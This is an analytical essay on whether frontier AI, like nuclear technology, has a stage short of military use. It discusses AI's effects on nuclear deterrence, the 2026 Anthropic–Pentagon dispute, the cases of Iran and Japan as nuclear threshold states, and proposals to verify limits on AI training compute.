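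Some strategists think an attack could be useful without destroying an opponent's entire nuclear arsenal. Under the theory of mutual assured destruction, an attack that destroys 90 percent of an arsenal is nearly worthless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. But those who favor "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to cripple an opponent's arsenal. If a leader would accept some retaliation, AI would not have to make the attack perfect, but it would still have to make an untested attack predictable enough for the leader to know roughly how many cities were at stake.

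### Where the gap is short and where it is long

Beyond the model, an influence operation needs only accounts, an audience and some knowledge of what the audience cares about. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, far more often than people did. But changing opinions does not necessarily make a government give way. Winter-Levy calls the record of using information operations, cyberattacks and sanctions to coerce nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

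Cyber operations also need little new hardware, and the 2026 tests showed that models can do much of the technical work. The remaining work depends mostly on the target. An intelligence service might attack a poorly defended company almost at once. It would probably need to keep undetected access to a nuclear command network for a long time before disabling it, and it would have to practice on a replica built from incomplete knowledge. The delay between having a capable model and being able to carry out such an attack could be long, even though the attackers build only software.

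Intelligence analysis may be the most direct way to turn an AI model into a threat to nuclear forces. Countries hide mobile missile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and it also has public photographs of Chinese launchers on parade. A model trained on this material could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. The defender can counter this cheaply by covering more roads, building decoys and driving faster, but only if it knows it needs to.

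Drones are different because a factory has to build each one. A developer can copy piloting software in seconds, but motors, batteries and explosives take time and money to make. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced its Replicator program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Press reports after the deadline put the number in the hundreds. A country that already makes drones in large numbers would need much less time, because it would mainly have to install and test new software.

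Turning AI models into military power would take longest in finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are quiet enough that they have occasionally collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But a navy would have to spread a great many sensors and underwater vehicles across the oceans, including waters where a rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

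As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. A century of progress would then arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. The example shows that slow military programs hurt defenders too. Construction of the first Columbia-class boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take about ten years. If an attacker needs a decade to place sensors, its rival has time to notice but may not have time to replace a fleet.

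### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company's conditions of use might be another barrier between AI models and military power, and a dispute in 2026 tested how strong they are. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the American government's classified networks, and it had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* dates these exclusions to the contract's renewal in 2025.

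Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts that early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded permission to use Anthropic's products for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products. On March 3 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

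Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The judge set the designation aside in August because the law in that case allowed it only for sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith.

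In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), found that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic would alter Claude to block functions the military considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing restrictions it disliked. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the legal question remains open.

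The restrictions had some force. The department evidently expected them to matter, since it gave up an established supplier rather than accept them, and Anthropic had also trained restrictions into the model. But they covered only two uses of one company's product, and the military could still use Claude for much else. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* noted that even an earlier ruling in Anthropic's favor left the department free to hire other contractors. A company's terms can therefore delay a particular use of a particular model, but they do little to stop a government that can find another supplier.

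They are also poor evidence of restraint by the state. A foreign government following the case would have seen an American company refuse two military uses and the US government try to override the refusal.

The dispute offers better evidence for the technical part of the gap. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and the removal was reportedly still under way in late September. It also rejected a system-by-system review of Claude's uses because of the delay and expense. Claude had apparently become part of too many military systems for the department to switch it off at once, and another company's model would need some of the same integration work before it could take over.

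### Whether AI can do the integration work itself

A capable model might shorten the gap by doing part of this work. It can write the software that connects it to a military database, generate test cases and draft training manuals. It may also speed up research on new weapons. Generous and colleagues give examples from civilian science. AI methods identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. An AI weather model reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the American government will automate military research and could move years or even centuries ahead of its rivals.

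These examples are better evidence of faster research than of faster deployment. Someone still has to make a new compound, build armor from it and test whether the armor stops a shell. Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to lag even if the technology changes overnight, particularly when a mistake could start a nuclear war. Pruet and colleagues judged in early 2026 that either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power, or nobody had found the right way to use it at scale.

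AI is likely to help most where the remaining work is software and paperwork. It could cut months from connecting a model to an intelligence database, for example, but would save proportionally less time on building ships or placing sensors across an ocean. The delay between having a model and turning it into military power would therefore shrink unevenly, and fastest where it was already short.

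### What a rival can see of the gap

The gap between an AI model and military power can give a state time without reassuring its rivals. To be reassured, a rival needs some way to tell that the state has not finished the remaining work, and preferably that it has chosen not to. Nuclear inspectors can at least track uranium, even if they cannot track weapons workshops.

Winter-Levy similarly distinguishes uses of AI that rivals could see from those they might miss. Other states could observe and respond to physical changes, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a large missile defense. If the United States began using AI to analyze intelligence it already collects, its rivals might not know. They would have the same difficulty detecting malicious software, staff training and secret doctrine. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that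 monitoring military AI would require intrusive access to states' military and economic secrets, which governments seldom grant.

Foreign governments can read the court records in the Anthropic case, and American defense budgets and procurement delays are often public. A rival can use these to get some idea of how far the United States has come in turning AI into military power, though classified programs could be well ahead of the public ones. American officials have less information about China, where Generous and colleagues believe that AI companies and the armed forces are already tightly integrated. Each side could therefore form quite a different estimate of the other's progress.

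Even an accurate estimate would show only that the work was unfinished. The American delays come from slow procurement and technical difficulty, not from a choice to hold back, and the government has been trying to remove them. A rival would therefore have little reason to treat the delays as a promise of restraint.

A state could show some restraint by publicly declining to build something large that it would need to turn AI models into military power, such as an ocean-wide sensor network, and letting others check. That might reassure a rival that its submarines would stay hidden. The rival still wouldn't know whether its mobile launchers and command networks were at risk, because the state could develop ways to threaten them inside existing buildings, using data and computers it already has.

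## The view that nuclear threshold status was not stable either

Some scholars of nuclear weapons doubt that a state can stop just short of a bomb without creating more danger for itself than it avoids. A state close to a bomb frightens its rivals but has no bomb to strike back with if they attack. People who look for an AI equivalent of nuclear threshold status often assume that the nuclear version works. If threshold status was never safe, AI's lack of an equivalent matters less than it first appears.

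Iran is the best evidence for these doubts. By 2023 it could have made the uranium for a bomb within weeks. In 2024 its officials threatened to build one, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Japan is a counterexample, since it could also build a bomb fairly quickly and no country has attacked it for that.

### The dispute over virtual nuclear arsenals

The argument was originally about disarmament. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. An attacker would then have to expect its victim to rearm and retaliate. As *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* recounts, Schell thought this could replace ordinary nuclear deterrence, with less risk of accidental nuclear war because no warheads would be ready to launch. He compared governments to chess players who have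 learned to call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He saw "enormous potential" in it, but admitted that nobody had worked it out well enough to make a final case.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz called virtual arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent", and the strategist Colin Gray called the idea "appallingly poor". Critics worried, among other things, that states without assembled weapons would race to rebuild them. If two disarmed rivals each needed 60 days to make a first weapon, and one secretly started ten days before the other, it would be the only nuclear power for ten days and could use that time to destroy the other's workshops. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to start early and to suspect that the other already had.

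Schell was counting on governments to foresee how such a race would end and to avoid the war that would set it off. Michael Quinlan, a former British defense ministry official, replied that it would be imprudent to rely on the "world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" that this assumed.

Many of these critics opposed nuclear disarmament, so they asked whether virtual arsenals were as good as real ones. Fuhrmann points out that the capacity to build a bomb could still deter rivals somewhat, even if less than a bomb does. He also notes that nobody can test Schell's proposal directly, because it describes a world in which every nuclear power has disarmed. Actual threshold states often face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. Iran faced two, the United States and Israel, although Israel does not acknowledge its arsenal. Iran's experience is therefore a good test of whether one state can safely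 stop short of a weapon when its rivals have not, though not of Schell's plan.

### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have also looked for an effect in the historical record. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) listed every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012, a total of 241 plants in 31 countries. They added these data to an existing statistical model of international conflict from 1945 to 2000. Each observation was a pair of countries in a given year, one as the possible attacker and the other as the possible target. The outcome was whether the possible attacker started a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war.

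Holding other factors at their average values, Fuhrmann and Tkach estimated that a target with nuclear latency was nearly 40 percent less likely to face such a dispute. The result held after they accounted for whether the target was trying to build nuclear weapons. Countries with latency seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the model included their own weapons programs. Fuhrmann and Tkach described their findings as far from definitive and stressed that they had found a correlation, not necessarily a cause.

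The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark reached a much less favorable result in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). Using a different research design and counting only violent disputes, they found no significant relationship between latency and being the target of one. But states with latency were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and predicted that it would do more harm than good to Iran's economy and security after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

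To get closer to cause and effect, Fuhrmann (2024), in *Reaping Rewards*, examined what happened when countries first acquired latency. Studying the moment of acquisition helps because countries with enrichment plants differ from other countries in many ways, some of which predate the plants. He looked at fatal disputes, international crises, how closely countries' foreign policies aligned, and where the United States stationed troops. His results broadly fit his theory that the benefits of latency are small and conditional.

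These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A government may stop making threats against a latent state and still be willing to attack it when the stakes are high enough. Violent disputes are also rarer than disputes in general, so a study that counts only violent ones may find no significant effect even if latency has a modest one.

Fuhrmann and Tkach defined latency broadly, counting any country without nuclear weapons that had at least one working plant. Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, therefore got the same score as Japan. About 40 percent of the plants in their data were such laboratories. A study that treats such different programs alike may tell us little about states that are weeks or months from a bomb.

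An average can also hide the most dangerous cases. In an invented example, countries without latency each have a 1 percent chance of being attacked in a year. Among 20 otherwise similar countries with latency, 18 have a 0.4 percent chance and 2 have a 2.4 percent chance. The average for the 20 is 0.6 percent, 40 percent lower than for the countries without latency, yet two of the 20 are more than twice as likely to be attacked as a country without it. Latency could thus protect most countries that have it and still endanger a country like Iran.

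### Why Iran's leaders first saw an advantage

When Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and enough for several more soon afterward. It had already enriched some uranium to 60 percent, which it could have used directly in a crude device. But American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the main work needed to turn the material into a weapon. Iran therefore still had the kind of technical gap between its capabilities and a finished weapon that is supposed to reassure rivals.

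To deter its enemies, Iran also relied on the armed groups it supported across the region, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, and on a large arsenal of missiles and drones. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst on Iran, follows how both fared between October 2023 and January 2025. Brewer had to infer much of what Iranian leaders believed from their actions, public statements, intelligence assessments and conversations with foreign officials.

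At first the nuclear program seemed to give Iran some leverage over Washington. Groups backed by Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States struck back in late October 2023. At IAEA board meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, the United States declined to censure Iran and discouraged European governments from doing so. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program and escalating in the region.

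Iranian officials appear to have taken this restraint as a sign of success. Right after the November meeting, Iran resumed faster production of 60 percent uranium. In January 2024 a television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. Eslami denied that Iran lacked the ability and said, "I think we have achieved such deterrence." The following month one of his predecessors, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, but each served its own purpose.

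But the United States had other reasons to hold back. It wanted to stop the war in Gaza from spreading, and it still hoped for a nuclear agreement with Iran and normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. It also needed time to move forces into the region. Brewer thinks these aims made Washington an "easy target" for Iranian threats. American restraint also had limits. After a militia killed three American service members in January 2024, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the militias there stopped their attacks within days. Latency may have contributed to American caution, but it is hard to say how much.

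### From open threats to secret work

On April 1, 2024, Israel struck Iran's consulate in Syria and killed seven officials of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran responded on April 13 with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the Guard Corps official responsible for defending nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked those sites. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would have "no choice" but to change its doctrine if its existence were at risk.

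Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the nuclear program, but they had not previously threatened to build a bomb if a rival crossed a particular line. The new threat was an example of the deterrence by proliferation that Fuhrmann describes. Israel's reply on April 19 was fairly small, destroying air-defense equipment that protected a nuclear site but not hitting the site. Iranian officials may have concluded that their threats had worked.

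Iran's position then got much worse. In September Israel killed most of Hezbollah's commanders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on October 1, but they did little damage. On October 26 Israel destroyed Iran's most capable air-defense systems and twelve machines used to mix solid fuel for missiles, and an American official described Iran as "essentially naked".

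Iranian leaders made very few nuclear threats in this period, although it was the time to repeat them if they still thought the threats protected them. Before the October 26 strikes, Eslami played down the chance that Iran would leave the Nonproliferation Treaty, explaining that parliament would first have to act and that a 90-day period for negotiations would follow. Brewer infers that the leadership had come to think its threats could invite an attack, or that it might have to carry them out.

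Meanwhile Iranian scientists were working on some of the steps Iran had previously left undone. Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modeling, metal research and work on conventional explosives that could help with a weapon. American officials did not consider this a new weapons program, but said it could "shrink the knowledge gap". American agencies had regularly judged that Iran was not doing the key work toward "a testable nuclear device", but by July they had dropped that line from their assessments. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began exploring how to make a cruder device more quickly.

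Iran was trying to get more protection from its option to build a bomb by secretly doing work that would let it build one faster. But its restraint on weapons work had been some of the best evidence that it had not decided to build a bomb. Israel and the United States could see part of the secret work, so Iran lost some of its ability to reassure them without gaining a weapon.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, conventional forces, much of its senior military leadership, and scientists whom Israel linked to weapons work. The United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Esfahan. The strikes set the program back considerably, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

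On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a larger war, this time to topple the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces. Iran struck American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf and showed that it could control the Strait of Hormuz. These responses harmed other countries, but they depended on conventional weapons and geography, not on the ability to build a bomb.

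### Whether the nuclear program caused the attack

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that, over the whole period, greater nuclear capability went with less security for Iran. It attributes this to the combination of weak conventional forces and a nuclear program that was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but exposed enough for them to attack.

The two trends do not by themselves show that the program made Iran less secure. Israel's campaign against Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses could explain both, because it left Iran easier to attack and gave Iranian leaders a reason to rely more on their nuclear option. An Iran without enrichment plants might also have come under attack after losing so much of its conventional strength. But the program clearly affected Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. The secret weapons-related work was a major factor in that decision,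 and the nuclear sites were among the main targets.

Brewer thinks American pressure explains why Israel spared Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 better than fear of an Iranian bomb does. That fear might have held Israel back, since Iran's conventional defenses were already weak. But the Biden administration had urged Israel not to hit nuclear or oil sites, and Israel wanted to avoid a break with the country that supplied its military aid. Israel attacked the nuclear sites eight months later, when Iran was closer to a bomb and the Trump administration was willing to approve the operation. If fear of a bomb had been the main restraint, it should have been at least as strong by then. This isn't conclusive, because Israel had also become more worried about Iran's weapons work and missile production.

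Iran's threat to build a bomb had several weaknesses. Iranian officials disagreed in public about what would lead Iran to build one. One set the line at an attack on Iranian soil, others at a threat to the state's existence, and the Guard Corps official at actions or even threats against nuclear sites. By early 2025 Israel had crossed most of these lines, but Iran had not built a bomb. Israel also had very good intelligence about the program, so it could expect to notice if Iran tried to build a weapon, and to bomb the relevant sites before Iran finished.

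Iran is an awkward case for Fuhrmann's theory, which says deterrence requires the ability to make fissile material, high stakes, and some reassurance that the state is not set on building a bomb. Iran met the first two conditions, but the third is debatable. American and Israeli intelligence agencies agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, defended the June 2025 attack by saying that Iran might have had a bomb in a year, or within a few months. Brewer concludes that Iran did meet the third condition, so deterrence should have succeeded. But he adds that, at Iran's level of capability, uncertainty about whether it was building a weapon could seem to decision-makers like "a distinction without a difference".

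The phrase makes sense because Israeli leaders would have gained little from knowing that Khamenei had not given the order. He could have given it in secret at any time, and they might then have had only months to find out and respond. As a state gets closer to a bomb, its rivals learn less from knowing that it has not decided to build one. Volpe expected this problem with states that go beyond producing fissile material.

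Fuhrmann could answer that Iran had not done enough to reassure anyone, and some evidence for this predates the attack. Iran had delayed the IAEA's investigation of possible undeclared material and sites, and had started research useful for a weapon. Fuhrmann needs such evidence because, if he inferred the lack of reassurance from the attack itself, no attack could count against his theory. Under a stricter definition of restraint, which requires cooperation with inspectors and no such research, Iran failed the third condition well before June 2025. The case then supports Fuhrmann's insistence on reassurance, though it also suggests that a state must do much more to reassure others than refrain from deciding to build a bomb.

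### Japan's similar means and different position

Japan's technical means are at least comparable to those Iran had. Fuhrmann and Tkach list it among the countries with commercial-scale plants, which can generally make the most fissile material. It already has tonnes of separated plutonium, and one tonne would be enough for about 125 bombs by the IAEA's measure of about 8 kilograms each. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a crude device overlap with estimates of how long Iran's remaining work would have taken.

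Japan's intentions may not always have been purely civilian either. Fuhrmann and Tkach suggest that Japan may have developed its plants partly to keep open the option of building a bomb, which would fit its bargaining over Okinawa. But Japan has not faced anything like the attacks on Iran.

Japan and Iran both joined the Nonproliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, so treaty membership doesn't explain the difference between them. The treaty also permits enrichment and reprocessing, which is one reason Whitlark and Mehta (2019) think latency may spread. The two countries differ more in how they have treated inspectors and in what foreign governments think they are doing. Japan opens its facilities to the IAEA. Iran shut inspectors out of its nuclear sites for a day after its April 2024 attack on Israel, when other governments were already worried that it might divert material.

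A year after the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed to benefit from latency. They can make fissile material, and few foreign observers believe they have crash programs to build a bomb. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, argue that latency leaves other countries unsure of a state's intentions because the same technology has civilian and military uses. Other governments can reduce that uncertainty about Japan by using a long record of inspections and much other evidence about its policy.

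The alliance with the United States probably matters as much. American protection gives Japan less reason to build its own bomb, and anyone who bombed a Japanese reprocessing plant would risk war with the United States. Washington would also have considerable influence over a Japanese government that considered breaking out. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* argues that, given these alliance commitments, a Japan that could build a bomb is preferable to one that couldn't build it or one that already had. China might well disagree, but it has to take the alliance into account even if it distrusts Japan.

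The comparison cannot show which of these differences matters most. Unlike Japan, Iran supported armed groups that were attacking its neighbors. An Iranian bomb would also have ended Israel's apparent nuclear monopoly in the region, whereas China, Japan's most powerful rival, would still have nuclear weapons if Japan built some. Japan's safety therefore does not prove that inspections would have protected Iran, but it is evidence against the idea that being close to a bomb is enough to provoke an attack.

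### Why the technical gap still matters

Iran and Japan both had a gap between their civilian technology and a weapon, but only Iran came under attack, so the gap alone was not enough to keep a threshold state safe. Its safety also depends on what rivals think it intends, how much they can check, who would defend it, and whether it can defend itself. Even if AI had a clear stage short of a weapon, a state that stopped there could still be attacked, as Iran was.

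Comparing Iran and Japan cannot show whether the gap between civilian technology and a weapon has any effect, because both countries had that gap. Testing this would require a state whose civilian technology was already a weapon.

The history of the Iranian program also suggests that rivals paid attention to the gap. For years American agencies could point to particular work that Iran was not doing. When Iranian scientists started related work, the agencies changed their assessment, and Israel treated the change as a reason to act. The gap had also left time for diplomacy. More than two decades passed between Iran's halt to its dedicated weapons program in 2003 and the attacks of June 2025, a period that included the years of the 2015 agreement. But the gap also allowed Israel to attack before Iran had a bomb to retaliate with.

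Even Japan's reputation depends partly on the gap between reactor fuel and a bomb. Foreign observers can believe that Japan has no crash weapons program because such a program would involve work that power companies do not do and that inspectors or intelligence agencies might notice. If reactor fuel could serve as a bomb without further work, Japan could still cite its alliance, its laws and its past conduct, but not its decision to leave a weapon unbuilt. Similarly, if a state's frontier AI model needed little or no further work before military use, rivals would have much less evidence by which to judge that state's intentions.

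## The view that states could create a stopping point by agreement

Even if frontier AI has no natural stage short of a weapon, governments could choose a stopping point and check that nobody passes it. The United States and the Soviet Union chose such a limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although nothing about a nuclear explosion changes at that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the cap as a precedent for limits on AI. The usual proposal for AI is a compute threshold, a limit or reporting duty based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

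An agreed limit could reassure rivals only if they could verify that a state was keeping to it. The technology partly determines how much inspection that requires and whether governments will accept it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections can endanger the country that allows them. Inspectors have to see enough to know whether a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government in a later war. An inspector who counts the tanks in a depot also learns where the depot is and how well the army guards it. If no level of access is both informative enough for one state and safe enough for the other, the two may fail to reach an agreement that both want.

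In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared technologies on two dimensions to see which ones make this trade-off worse. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to detect cheating.

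Integration is how widely a technology is used within armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, inspections do more damage to the inspected state, because an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many other things.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle to an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Neither problem is severe | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
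| Low | Low | Cheating is hard to detect, but inspections reveal little else | Production of nuclear material |
| High | High | Inspections reveal a lot, but states need fewer of them | Warships |
| Low | High | States need intrusive inspections and cannot safely allow them | Anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". It is the worst case because any extra access that would help inspectors detect cheating would also expose more secrets.

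Nuclear threshold states can reassure others partly because inspectors can check that a plant makes only reactor fuel without learning much about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. Inspectors do have to go inside the plant, and West German officials worried in 1967 that they would steal industrial secrets there, but the officials raised no military concerns beyond the nuclear program.

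### What the history of 24 technologies shows

To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or to carry one, 24 in all. Five of them changed enough over time to count twice, which made 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both dimensions, then studied successful and failed negotiations to identify the obstacles to agreement. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

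Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show why the combination makes agreement difficult. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle. American officials thought a ban on anti-satellite weapons would require inspections, but feared what inspectors would learn about other military and commercial systems. Yet in 1987 the two governments agreed to highly intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles.

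The study is less conclusive than the count of 23 suggests. Vaynman and Volpe developed the theory and coded the cases themselves, and five cases are few on which to call a category hopeless. They also gave modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same ratings: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, and chemical weapons have an intrusive inspection system. The ratings alone are therefore not enough to predict whether states will reach an agreement.

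### Missile silos, biotechnology and AI computing clusters

Missiles in silos rate high on distinguishability and low on integration, but military and space rockets were once harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Washington wanted to inspect both military and space launch sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centers. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Integration stayed low because long-range rockets had only a few uses, all of them expensive.

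This history gives some support to the idea that governments can create a line. The difference between missiles and space rockets came partly from where each government put them, and governments could make similar choices about AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips in declared facilities, away from unrelated computers, so that inspectors would see less of anything else.

Biotechnology rates low on distinguishability. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Biotechnology's military uses are narrow, but its civilian uses are spread across much of the economy, and an inspector looking for a weapon could learn a company's trade secrets. Daley adds that talks on verification also failed for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over export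 controls.

Daley places AI computing clusters between silos and biotechnology. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a large cluster because it needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of power and heavy cooling. But its owner can switch it between civilian and military work without outsiders noticing, so clusters belong with biotechnology on distinguishability. They are already highly integrated into civilian life, and are becoming more integrated into military work as armed forces adopt the same models civilians use.

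On these ratings, clusters fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reach the same conclusion about AI in general and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". But they are predicting this from their theory. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, and they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, as many military uses of AI do.

A compute threshold partly avoids the problem because it applies to training for any purpose. Inspectors need to know how much computation went into a model, not whether it is for a hospital or an air force. But civilian developers would have to accept the same rule, and inspections could still expose secrets because the clusters also do other sensitive work.

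### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley considers a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to prohibit runs of that size unless the developer has declared them and allows monitoring. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters must keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical office compares these records with lists of chips and asks for access if something looks wrong.

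To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the office might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, how much data moves between them, and perhaps what the training program is doing. Some of this is valuable intelligence because it could show how quickly a country can gather computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its training.

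Sending only summaries would help only partly. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and a record of outages could show how reliable the country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption. It could also store the reports and analyze them again years later with better AI.

Daley worries most that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

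Similarly, in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on a technical calculation. The two sides had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

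Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state is complying and let that state check what they collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements generally rely on tools that are not yet good enough for the purpose, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

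### Why detection after training may come too late

The timing of detection matters more for AI than for nuclear material, because a developer that finishes a training run already has the model, while a state that diverts enriched uranium still has to build a weapon. The hypothetical cluster described earlier, which performed 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 20 days. If inspectors checked its records once a month, the run could start and finish between checks.

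Once a state had trained such a model, other states could not be sure that every copy was gone. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save versions as they go. Even an honest government might be unable to prove that it had deleted them all, and a hidden copy might need only a few chips to run.

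Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. But even with perfect monitoring, his agreement would let a developer finish a run it had declared and use the model. Rivals would get some of the notice that the weaponization gap gives in the nuclear case, but the agreement would not make the developer stop.

### A draft agreement that would stop training

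The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would go much further. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, and their aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its main terms are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
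- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Runs above 10^22 operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility open to inspection.
- Governments restrict research that would make general AI more capable or verification harder.

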